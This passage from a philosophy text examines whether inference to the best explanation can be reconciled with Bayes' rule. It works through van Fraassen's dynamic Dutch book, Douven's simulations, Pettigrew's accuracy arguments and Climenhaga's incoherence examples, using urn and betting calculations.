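Suppose the bonus in the urn example is 1/6. After a violet draw, H1 has 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, while H2 still has 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 2/3, gives new credences of 3/4 and 1/4. With a bonus of zero, the rule is the same as Bayes' rule.

There is some evidence that people reason this way. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, describe an experiment in which 26 participants watched someone draw ten balls from one of two urns, without knowing which urn it was. After each draw, they rated how well each urn would explain the balls drawn so far and said how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. A statistical model that used both their ratings and the correct Bayesian probabilities accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their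 credences, compared with 83 per cent for a model that used the probabilities alone. This suggests that judgements about explanation influence people's credences, but it does not show that they should.

### How the bets work

Suppose Ruth has decided to follow the bonus rule and will buy or sell any bet at a price she considers fair. A bookmaker who knows her rule offers her two bets before the draw and a third if the ball is violet.

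1. Ruth sells the bookmaker a ticket for £16. It pays £24 if H1 is true, but if the ball is green the sale is void and she returns the £16. She considers this fair because her credence in H1, conditional on violet, is 2/3, and two thirds of £24 is £16.
2. She bets £1 at even odds that the ball will be violet. This is also fair, since she thinks the two colours equally likely.
3. If the ball is violet, she buys the ticket back for £18. Her credence in H1 is now 3/4, and three quarters of £24 is £18.

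| | Violet ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +£16 | void |
| Bet on violet | +£1 | −£1 |
| Buying the ticket back | −£18 | none |
| **Total** | **−£1** | **−£1** |

Trading the ticket costs Ruth £2 if the ball is violet and nothing if it is green. Combined with the bet on violet, the trade loses her £1 whichever colour comes up, and she never finds out what is in the urn. The bookmaker can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. If Ruth had followed Bayes' rule, she would have paid only £16 to get the ticket back, and the bookmaker would have had no certain profit.

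These bets form a dynamic Dutch book, which is a set of bets made before and after new evidence that together lose money whatever happens, though each is fair by the bettor's credences at the time. David Lewis devised the argument and presented it in a Princeton seminar in the 1970s, where van Fraassen learned of it. Lewis proved that a bookmaker can construct such a set against anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule in any way. If a rule makes credences too low instead of too high, the bookmaker reverses the trades.

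Ruth's monetary loss is meant to reveal a fault in her credences. She prices the same ticket at £16 on the supposition that the ball is violet, but at £18 after learning only that it is violet. She could have calculated her loss before making the first bet. Van Fraassen says that opinions exist to guide us successfully through life, so a reasonable person should not adopt opinions that rule out success from the start.

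Van Fraassen concludes only that if we commit ourselves to a rule, it must not go beyond Bayes' rule, not that everyone must follow Bayes' rule. The bookmaker can plan a certain profit only because Ruth has decided in advance what her credence will be after a violet draw, so he knows what she would then pay for the ticket. Lewis thought that a rational person would know in advance what they would come to believe after any evidence. Van Fraassen disagrees, in keeping with his voluntarism. He thinks that people can rationally wait for the evidence and then embrace a bold new hypothesis, and calls himself "a probabilist, though not a Bayesian". His argument therefore does not apply to a scientist who sometimes gives extra credence to a beautiful explanation without making it a policy.

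### Can a different prior remove the loss?

Douven helped Ladyman and colleagues defend the bad lot argument, but he rejects this one. In *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent* (1998), he promised a strategy for inferring to the best explanation "free of charge", and he developed it in a paper the following year. He argued that the sure loss results from the bonus rule combined with the person's other rules, including the rule for deciding which bets to accept, so we should judge the whole package. Using a principle of choice proposed by Patrick Maher, he showed that some packages with a non-Bayesian rule avoid dynamic Dutch books.

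One of his suggestions is to change the prior. For any rule that gives a definite credence after each possible piece of evidence, there is another prior from which Bayes' rule gives the same results. Someone who adopts that prior can reach the credences the bonus rule gives by using Bayes' rule, and so avoids the dynamic Dutch book.

Van Fraassen had considered something similar in his version of the betting argument, where a Bayesian called Peter bets on the die with ten possible biases. A travelling preacher persuades Peter to reward explanatory hypotheses, so that after four aces his credence in a fifth will be 0.9 instead of 0.87. The preacher adds that Peter should change his present conditional credences to match. A friend then sells Peter three bets for $1,371.72 and buys one of them back if the first four tosses are aces. Peter loses $71.72 whatever happens.

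But Peter still uses his old credences to price the bets, which is not what the preacher told him to do. He pays $325.05 for a bet that pays $10,000 if there are four aces and then something else. If his credence in a fifth ace after four were already 0.9, and his credence in the first four were unchanged, he would pay only $253.33. The difference, $71.72, is his entire loss. So van Fraassen's story does not refute Douven's suggestion.

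A better objection, from Pettigrew, is that the new prior violates Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires our credence in an event, given that its chance is some number, to equal that number. If H1 is true, two of the three balls in the urn are violet, so the chance of drawing violet is 2/3, but the new prior has to give this draw a credence of 3/4 conditional on H1. Someone with this prior would pay 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if the ball is violet, with the bet void unless H1 is true. They would pay the same for a ticket on green that is void unless H2 is true. One of these bets must stand, and it is worth only about 67p. The buyer will therefore lose about 8p on average whichever hypothesis is true, although a loss is not certain.

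Pettigrew also points out that switching to a new prior without new evidence departs from Bayes' rule, so a bookmaker can exploit the switch. This objection doesn't apply to someone who had the unusual prior all along. But that person follows Bayes' rule and gives no bonus to anything, so the first half of van Fraassen's dilemma applies to them.

Douven recognised that the new prior might be open to some betting argument, and replied that people can foresee a loss and refuse the last bet. Ruth, for example, could refuse to buy back her ticket. She would then have the £16 she was paid for the ticket and the £1 she won on violet, but would owe £24 if H1 is true. Since her credence in H1 is now 3/4, she expects to pay out £18 of that £24, which is £1 more than the £17 she has. If the bookmaker offers her the ticket for £17.99, buying it is better by her own credences than refusing. Pettigrew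 argues that looking ahead generally fails because taking the last bet still has a higher expected value than refusing it, even for someone who remembers all the earlier bets.

Douven is right that a person can use a non-Bayesian rule and avoid sure losses. In the urn example, however, the person must either hold a prior that conflicts with known chances or be willing to act against their own credences.

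### Is it worth the risk to learn faster?

In a later reply, Douven accepts that the bonus rule exposes people to sure losses. He points out that few of us ever meet a bookmaker who knows our rule for changing credences, and argues that the bonus rule may have advantages that outweigh this small risk. In a 2013 paper and in his book *The Art of Abduction* (2022), he argues that speed is one of these advantages.

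Douven tested this with computer simulations. In Pettigrew's description, an urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, so there are eleven hypotheses about how many are violet. For each hypothesis, Douven simulated 1,000 runs of 500 draws with replacement. One simulated learner used Bayes' rule and another used the bonus rule, and both started with equal credence in every hypothesis. He recorded when each learner's credence in the true hypothesis first rose above 0.9, and when it rose above 0.9 and stayed there. Whichever hypothesis was true, the most likely draw for each of these came earlier with the bonus rule.

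Douven and Schupbach explain why reaching a high credence sooner might matter. If we need a high credence before we may assert something or act on it, a scientist who uses the bonus rule could publish before a Bayesian rival, and a stock trader who uses it could buy before the price goes up.

Pettigrew objects that some terrible rules do even better by this measure. Under one such rule, a learner keeps her opinions unchanged for the first nine draws. After the tenth, she counts the violet balls drawn, becomes certain that the urn contains exactly that number, and never changes her mind. If she ever finds the truth, she does so at the tenth draw, sooner than either of Douven's learners is likely to. But if five of the ten balls are violet, ten draws will include exactly five violet ones only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise she stays wrong for ever. Douven could reply that a learner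 who follows his rule, unlike this one, keeps learning from the evidence. That is a real difference, but relying on it concedes that speed alone is not a good reason to prefer a rule.

Douven's comparison also makes both learners wait for a credence of 0.9, which favours the one whose credences rise faster. Suppose that announcing a true hypothesis earns one point and announcing a false one loses one point. A Bayesian who wants a high score will then announce a hypothesis as soon as its credence exceeds 0.5. If publishing early is valuable, Bayesians can publish at a lower credence and do not need to inflate their credences.

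Pettigrew's main argument is that, by our own present credences, Bayes' rule is the best guide to future choices. Suppose that after a violet draw someone offers Ruth the £24 ticket on H1 for £17. If she follows the bonus rule, she will value it at £18 and buy it. But before the draw, she thinks that H1 will be true in only two thirds of the cases where the ball is violet. By that estimate the ticket is worth £16, so she expects to lose £1 by buying it. She should therefore hope to follow Bayes' rule after the draw.

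Peter M. Brown proved a general version of this result in 1976. Whatever decision people will face after the evidence comes in, following another rule never has higher expected utility, by their prior probabilities, than following Bayes' rule. It has lower expected utility if there is any chance that the two rules would lead to different choices. Pettigrew extends the proof to a series of decisions, assuming that people can tell from their evidence at each point which decision they face.

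This is more damaging to the bonus rule than the Dutch book is, because it applies to ordinary decisions as well as to a bookmaker's traps. Douven says we care about how well a rule actually serves us, not about how well we expect it to. Pettigrew agrees, but answers that we have to choose a rule before we know how things will turn out. In the same way, we care about our actual pain, so we choose the painkiller we expect to work best. If Ruth has reason to think good explanations are true more often than her prior implies, she should change her prior and then follow Bayes' rule.

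### Which rule is more accurate?

Douven also objects that bets test how well credences guide action, while the dispute is about what to believe. Many Bayesians agree and now defend their rule on grounds of accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Van Fraassen had already used this measure against the preacher's rule. By Peter's original credences, announcing 0.87 for a fifth ace has an expected penalty of 0.1131, and announcing 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.114.

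The general result is similar to Brown's. Bayes' rule gives people the credences with the highest expected accuracy, as calculated from their own priors. A stronger result does not depend on expectations. If someone combines a prior with a non-Bayesian rule, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule would give more accurate credences overall in every possible case.

Douven answers with another simulation, which compared the accuracy of the two rules at five points during 1,000 draws from the ten-ball urn. The bonus rule was more accurate more often, but usually by a small margin, while Bayes' rule was far more accurate in the remaining cases. Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to a drug with three equally likely effects: a very slight improvement, a slight improvement, and complications far worse than the disease. Nobody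 should take such a drug, even though it helps in most cases.

Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers found a larger advantage for the bonus rule in simulated groups, whose members drew balls and then moved their credences towards the average credence of like-minded members. Pettigrew replies that this was not a fair test of Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian would treat the other members' credences as evidence of what they had drawn, rather than averaging them.

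Some other alternatives to Bayes' rule, unlike the bonus rule, reward every hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence. De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) tested such rules in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*. They used a computer model of a stock market, with 289 hypotheses about how one group of traders behaves, and gave each hypothesis the same prior. In 20 scenarios, they measured how close each rule came to the true hypothesis or to its predictions. One of the new rules did best in 15 scenarios but came last in some of the others. Bayes' rule did best in 3.

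The details make this striking score less impressive. The winning rule scores a hypothesis by multiplying its likelihood by its Bayesian credence. When all the priors are equal, this has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule twice to the same evidence. Counting evidence twice makes people overconfident, which does the most harm when the evidence is misleading. But De Pretis and colleagues always used the most probable outcome given the true hypothesis, so they did not test the rules on misleading evidence. Their results do not contradict the proofs in favour of Bayes' rule, which concern average performance over all the evidence that might turn up.

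Even if the simulations had shown that a bonus is worth having, they would not help scientific realists much. In the urn simulations, the "best explanation" is just the hypothesis that makes the draws most probable. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make identical predictions, so they would share that bonus equally. Realists need a bonus for simplicity or some other merit that does not affect a theory's predictions, and drawing balls from an urn cannot show whether such a bonus leads to the truth.

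## Whether explanation can guide belief within Bayes' rule

Many defenders of IBE answer van Fraassen's dilemma by accepting Bayes' rule and arguing that explanation helps to settle the priors and likelihoods that go into it. Someone who reasons this way follows the rule and adds no bonus to the probability of the best explanation, so a bookmaker cannot exploit them. IBE is not redundant either, because people still need a way to set their priors and likelihoods.

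### Okasha's reply

Okasha (2000), in *Van Fraassen's critique of inference to the best explanation*, imagines a doctor examining a young child who is in pain. She considers two diagnoses, a torn ligament and a pulled muscle, and judges the torn ligament the better explanation because children of this age often tear ligaments but rarely pull muscles, and because the symptoms are just what she would expect from a torn ligament. The first reason gives the torn ligament a higher prior, and the second a higher likelihood.

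To put made-up numbers on this, suppose that the priors are 0.6 for the ligament and 0.4 for the muscle, and that the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.3:

torn ligament: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

pulled muscle: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

new credence in a torn ligament = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 0.82

The doctor has favoured the better explanation and followed Bayes' rule exactly. Okasha thinks this holds in general, because anyone who considers one theory a better explanation than another must give the better one a higher prior, a higher likelihood or both.

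Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, points out that Okasha's claim that a better explanation has a higher prior or likelihood is slightly too strong. An astronomer in 1600 could have thought that Copernicus explained the motions of the planets better than Ptolemy did, but still have given Copernicus's theory a lower prior because it conflicted with the accepted physics. The likelihoods would not have compensated, since the two theories fitted the observations about equally well. Lange suggests on Okasha's behalf the weaker claim that explanatory merit always adds something to the prior or the likelihood, though other considerations may outweigh it.

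Lange rejects even the weaker claim. Mars is closest to the earth, and brightest, when it is opposite the sun in the sky. On Copernicus's theory this has to happen, because the earth is then between Mars and the sun. On Ptolemy's theory, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre orbits the earth, and it is always closest when opposite the sun only if the small circle turns at exactly the same rate as the sun goes round the earth. If Ptolemy's theory leaves the speeds open, this suspicious coincidence gives it a low likelihood. If the theory includes the right speeds, its likelihood is 1, but the coincidence gives it a low prior. Lange objects that Okasha's approach treats the same fault as a low likelihood in one case and a low prior in the other, and so misses what is wrong with the explanation.

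This is less worrying because building the right speeds into Ptolemy's theory lowers its prior by the same factor as it raises its likelihood. Suppose that the theory with open speeds has a prior of 0.8, and that the chance of the right speeds is one in a hundred. Prior times likelihood is then 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. With the right speeds built in, the prior is 0.008 and the likelihood is 1, so the product is the same. Lange accepts that the approach gives the right answer, but he objects that it treats the poor explanation as a by-product of the low probability, when the poor explanation should be a reason for the low probability.

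Okasha also points out that scientists often respond to surprising evidence by inventing a new hypothesis, and that Bayes' rule does not cover this. The rule updates existing credences, and nobody has a credence in a hypothesis they have never thought of. If the doctor who knew of three diseases and gave 0.60 to unknown causes hears of a fourth disease, she has to move some of the 0.60 to it, and Bayes' rule does not determine how much. Explanation could guide her choice without conflicting with the rule. Van Fraassen can accept this, since he thinks people may rationally embrace a bold new hypothesis. He would deny only that the quality of the explanation obliges her to choose a particular figure.

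### Lovely explanations and likely ones

If a good explanation is simply one with a high prior and a high likelihood, then "infer the best explanation" seems to mean no more than "believe what is most probable". Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, say "inference to the best hypothesis" would be a better name.

Lipton avoided the problem by distinguishing the *loveliest* explanation, which would provide the most understanding if true, from the *likeliest*, which is most probably true. The two can differ. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely true but provides almost no understanding. A conspiracy theory may tie together many puzzling events and still be very unlikely. In Lipton's version of IBE, we use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

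The doctor, for example, probably does not know the figure of 0.9. But she can picture how a torn ligament would make the knee swell and where it would hurt, and if this fits what she sees, she can judge that the injury would make these symptoms probable. Lipton thought that scientists also use simplicity and unity to help set priors. On this view, Bayes' rule describes how credences should change, and people manage to change them that way by thinking about explanations.

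Dellsén's *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* cites psychological research that supports part of this. People are often bad at reasoning with probabilities, but they readily prefer explanations that are simple, account for more of the facts and fit what they already believe. This shows that people can use loveliness as a guide, but not that it is a good one. In a passage that Lange quotes, van Fraassen called judgements of simplicity and explanatory power "specifically human concerns" that cannot rationally guide belief.

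Dellsén thinks that Lipton's proposal is too ambitious for another reason. In his example, a detective finds a woman shot dead in her home. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective considers three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The first hypothesis explains the absence of a note better than suicide does, so it has a higher likelihood. It also has a higher prior than the third, because contract killings are very rare. The detective can therefore conclude, without calculating anything, that the first hypothesis is the most probable of the three being considered.

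She cannot conclude that he probably did it. When we compare two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

This ratio depends only on the two hypotheses, so it doesn't determine the probability that both are false, which is the concern in the bad lot argument. In Okasha's example, a torn ligament is 4.5 times as probable as a pulled muscle whatever other injuries are possible, but its probability is 0.82 only if there are no other possibilities. Dellsén therefore uses explanation only to rank the available hypotheses, which is enough for his purpose of choosing working hypotheses by IBE.

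### Does anything oblige us to prefer good explanations?

Pettigrew recalls an evening at his friend Robert's house when they had seen that the bathroom was empty. From the kitchen, they then saw a shadow go to the bathroom and come back, followed by a second shadow coming out. Pettigrew decided that they had failed to notice Robert's mother going in. Robert decided that it was a ghost, and still believes it. Each thought he had the best explanation, and both could have followed Bayes' rule, since Robert may have started with a higher credence in ghosts.

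Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the Bayesian framework*, objects that replies like Okasha's leave people too free in their choice of priors. On subjective Bayesianism, the dominant version, people may have any priors that obey the axioms of probability. They may even give the highest priors to the clumsiest explanations, and Bayes' rule will then lead them to conclusions that no defender of IBE would accept. Weisberg therefore thinks that van Fraassen's argument is less misguided than most writers suppose. He says that combining IBE with Bayes' rule requires an objective Bayesianism, which limits the priors that a rational person may have.

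The limits are hard to specify. Requiring people to end up with more credence in whichever hypothesis better explains the evidence would sometimes favor the less supported one. For example, the sun and moon look the same size from the earth because the sun is about 400 times as wide and about 400 times as far away. Lange notes that a common cause would explain this match better than coincidence does, yet coincidence is the better supported hypothesis. Dellsén prefers Leah Henderson's suggestion that a preference for good explanations follows from limits that some Bayesians already accept for other reasons. One of these is the maximum entropy principle, which says, roughly, that our priors should assume as little as possible beyond what we know. If Henderson is right, defenders of IBE need not add a separate rule favoring good explanations.

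Weisberg's point matters most in the dispute about unobservable things. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, so they have equal likelihoods, and by the formula above the ratio between their probabilities never changes. Someone who starts out thinking them equally probable will therefore never come to prefer relativity by following Bayes' rule. To show that this person is making a mistake, realists must show that rationality requires a prior that favours relativity, which van Fraassen, as a voluntarist, denies. Iranzo (2008), in *Bayesianism and inference to the best explanation*, similarly objects that Okasha shows that we may consistently let explanation affect our probabilities, but not why we should.

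### Is being explanatory a further piece of evidence?

Roche and Sober argue that explanation should not affect our probabilities at all. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and X the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They ask whether someone who already knows O should become more confident of H on learning X. Their answer is no:

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O)

In their example, we study many people who developed lung cancer after the age of 50 and find that 70 per cent of them (an illustrative figure) had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before turning 50. If all we know about Susan is that she developed lung cancer after 50, our credence that she had smoked that much should be 0.7.

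The fact that 70 per cent of the patients smoked heavily does not establish that smoking causes cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Susan's smoking explains her cancer if smoking causes cancer, but not if Fisher was right. The frequency is 70 per cent in either case, so learning which theory is true should not change our credence that Susan smoked heavily.

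Roche and Sober extend this argument to priors. Today's prior is usually yesterday's credence after earlier evidence, so the argument applies to it too. Some priors may rest on no evidence, but then nobody can know how much the hypothesis will explain. For example, the hypothesis that Susan smoked heavily would explain a lot if she got cancer and much less if she did not.

McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, reply that evidence can support a belief without making it more probable. Someone who examines an ordinary die should have a credence of 5/6 that the next roll will not be a one. After a million rolls, about a sixth of them ones, the credence should still be 5/6, but far more evidence supports it. McCain and Poston call this an increase in the *weight* of evidence, as opposed to its *balance*. In the same way, discovering how smoking causes cancer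 further supports the claim that it does. If some of the statistics later turned out to be fabricated, we could keep our high credence because we would still have the causal explanation.

This is a real benefit, but Roche and Sober's equation still holds because the credence itself does not change. The smoking example has a more serious limitation. We already know from a large sample how often cancer patients smoked, so explanation adds nothing to our estimate. With a small sample, or none, learning that smoking causes cancer could change that estimate. McCain and Poston similarly argue that a causal explanation can change what it is reasonable to think about an unknown chance. Scientists have no sample of universes with and without electrons, so the smoking example does not show whether explanation is relevant to belief in electrons.

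Another reply accepts the equation but separates belief from credence. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* gives the example of a phone stolen by either Jake or Barbara. The only evidence is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. That makes it about 0.91 probable that Jake did it, but many philosophers think we should not believe he did on this basis alone. Suppose instead that men and women steal phones equally often, but this phone held pictures proving that Jake had committed a crime. Even if the probability is again 0.91, it now seems reasonable to believe that he did it, because his motive helps us understand the theft. Explanation might thus help justify a belief without raising its probability. This would give IBE a role that Bayes' rule does not already fill, but van Fraassen could ask why we should believe a theory that gives us more understanding, and not merely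 use it.

### Best explanations that contradict each other

Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, shows that bringing back the bonus, to give explanation more credit than Bayes' rule allows, leads to a worse problem than sure losses over time.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twice to decide which urn to put in front of you. If the first toss lands heads, the second selects either an urn with four white balls or one with four black balls. If the first toss lands tails, the second selects either an urn with two black balls and two white ones or one with three black balls and one white one. You draw a black ball.

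Tails on the first toss explains a black ball better than heads does, because the probability of a black ball is 5/8 after tails and 1/2 after heads. Among the four urns, the all-black urn is the best explanation, because it makes a black ball certain. But that urn is used only after heads, so you contradict yourself if you believe the best explanation in both cases.

The bonus rule produces a similar conflict between credences. After a black draw, "heads" and "the all-black urn" must be true or false together, because the only other urn used after heads has no black balls. With a bonus of 1/8, however, they get different credences:

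| | Bayes' rule | Bonus rule |
|---|---|---|
| The first toss was heads | 4/9 | 4/11 |
| The urn is all black | 4/9 | 6/11 |

Credences like these violate the axioms of probability at a single moment, whereas Ruth's credences in the earlier betting example satisfied the axioms both before and after the draw.

Requiring the best explanation to be good enough doesn't solve the problem. Climenhaga imagines a jury that must decide who killed Mr Boddy, why, and whether the killer planned it. The evidence leaves three equally probable stories:

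- Plum killed him in self-defence, without planning it.
- Plum killed him for money, and planned it.
- Green killed him in self-defence, and planned it.

In Climenhaga's set-up, Plum is the killer in two of the three stories, the motive is self-defence in two, and the killing is planned in two. Each of these answers therefore has a probability of 2/3, and each is also the best explanation of the evidence that the killer used a revolver, but no story combines all three.

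A defender of the bonus could make the rule consistent by awarding it only to complete descriptions of the world and working out the other credences from those. Climenhaga objects that real people cannot list such descriptions, and that this approach ignores how well the simpler hypotheses explain the evidence. In the urn example, heads would gain credence because it goes with the all-black urn, even though tails explains the black ball better. These problems do not affect Okasha's account, which gives no bonus.

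### Do better explanations say too much?

Van Fraassen gave another argument in 1983, which applies even to people who follow Bayes' rule. McCain and Poston set it out roughly as follows.

1. If one theory says everything that another says, and more besides, it cannot be more probable than the other.
2. A feature of a theory gives us more reason to believe it only if it makes the theory more likely to be true.
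3. So the fact that a theory tells us more is no reason to believe it.
4. Better explanations often are better because they tell us more.
5. So the fact that one theory explains better than another is no reason to believe it instead.

A theory is at least as probable to be empirically adequate as to be true, because any true theory is empirically adequate. This is a theorem of probability, so no amount of evidence can reverse it. For the same reason, "it will rain and the trains will be late" cannot be more probable than "it will rain".

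But the same reasoning counts against almost any belief. In McCain and Poston's example, your pizza has vanished from the fridge, and you conclude that your roommate ate it. Adding this belief to your others makes it less probable that all your beliefs are true, as adding any uncertain belief would. If that were a reason not to add it, you should believe only what is certain. The reasoning would also count against constructive empiricists' belief that a theory is empirically adequate, because that belief is partly about future observations. As Sober pointed out, the theory is even more likely to be empirically adequate on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays than on every day of the week, but nobody thinks we should believe only that.

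The argument also does not apply to most rival theories. Newton's laws, for example, replaced Kepler's rather than adding to them. If two theories contradict each other, neither is an extension of the other, and the more informative one may well be more probable. McCain and Poston describe two rival explanations with priors of 0.3 and 0.7. The first gives each of two independent pieces of evidence a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.3. After both pieces are observed, Bayes' rule raises the first explanation's probability from 0.3 to about 0.79.

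Special relativity and Lorentz's theory are rivals too, if we take relativity to include the claim that there is no ether at rest. Neither theory then entails the other, so the theorem does not settle which is more probable. If we take relativity to include no claim about the ether, Lorentz's theory makes more claims, and the theorem favours relativity, if anything. Either way, van Fraassen's argument gives no reason against preferring relativity. But McCain and Poston's calculation does not support that preference, because the better explanation in their example is more probable because it predicts the evidence better, and relativity does not predict the evidence better than Lorentz's theory.
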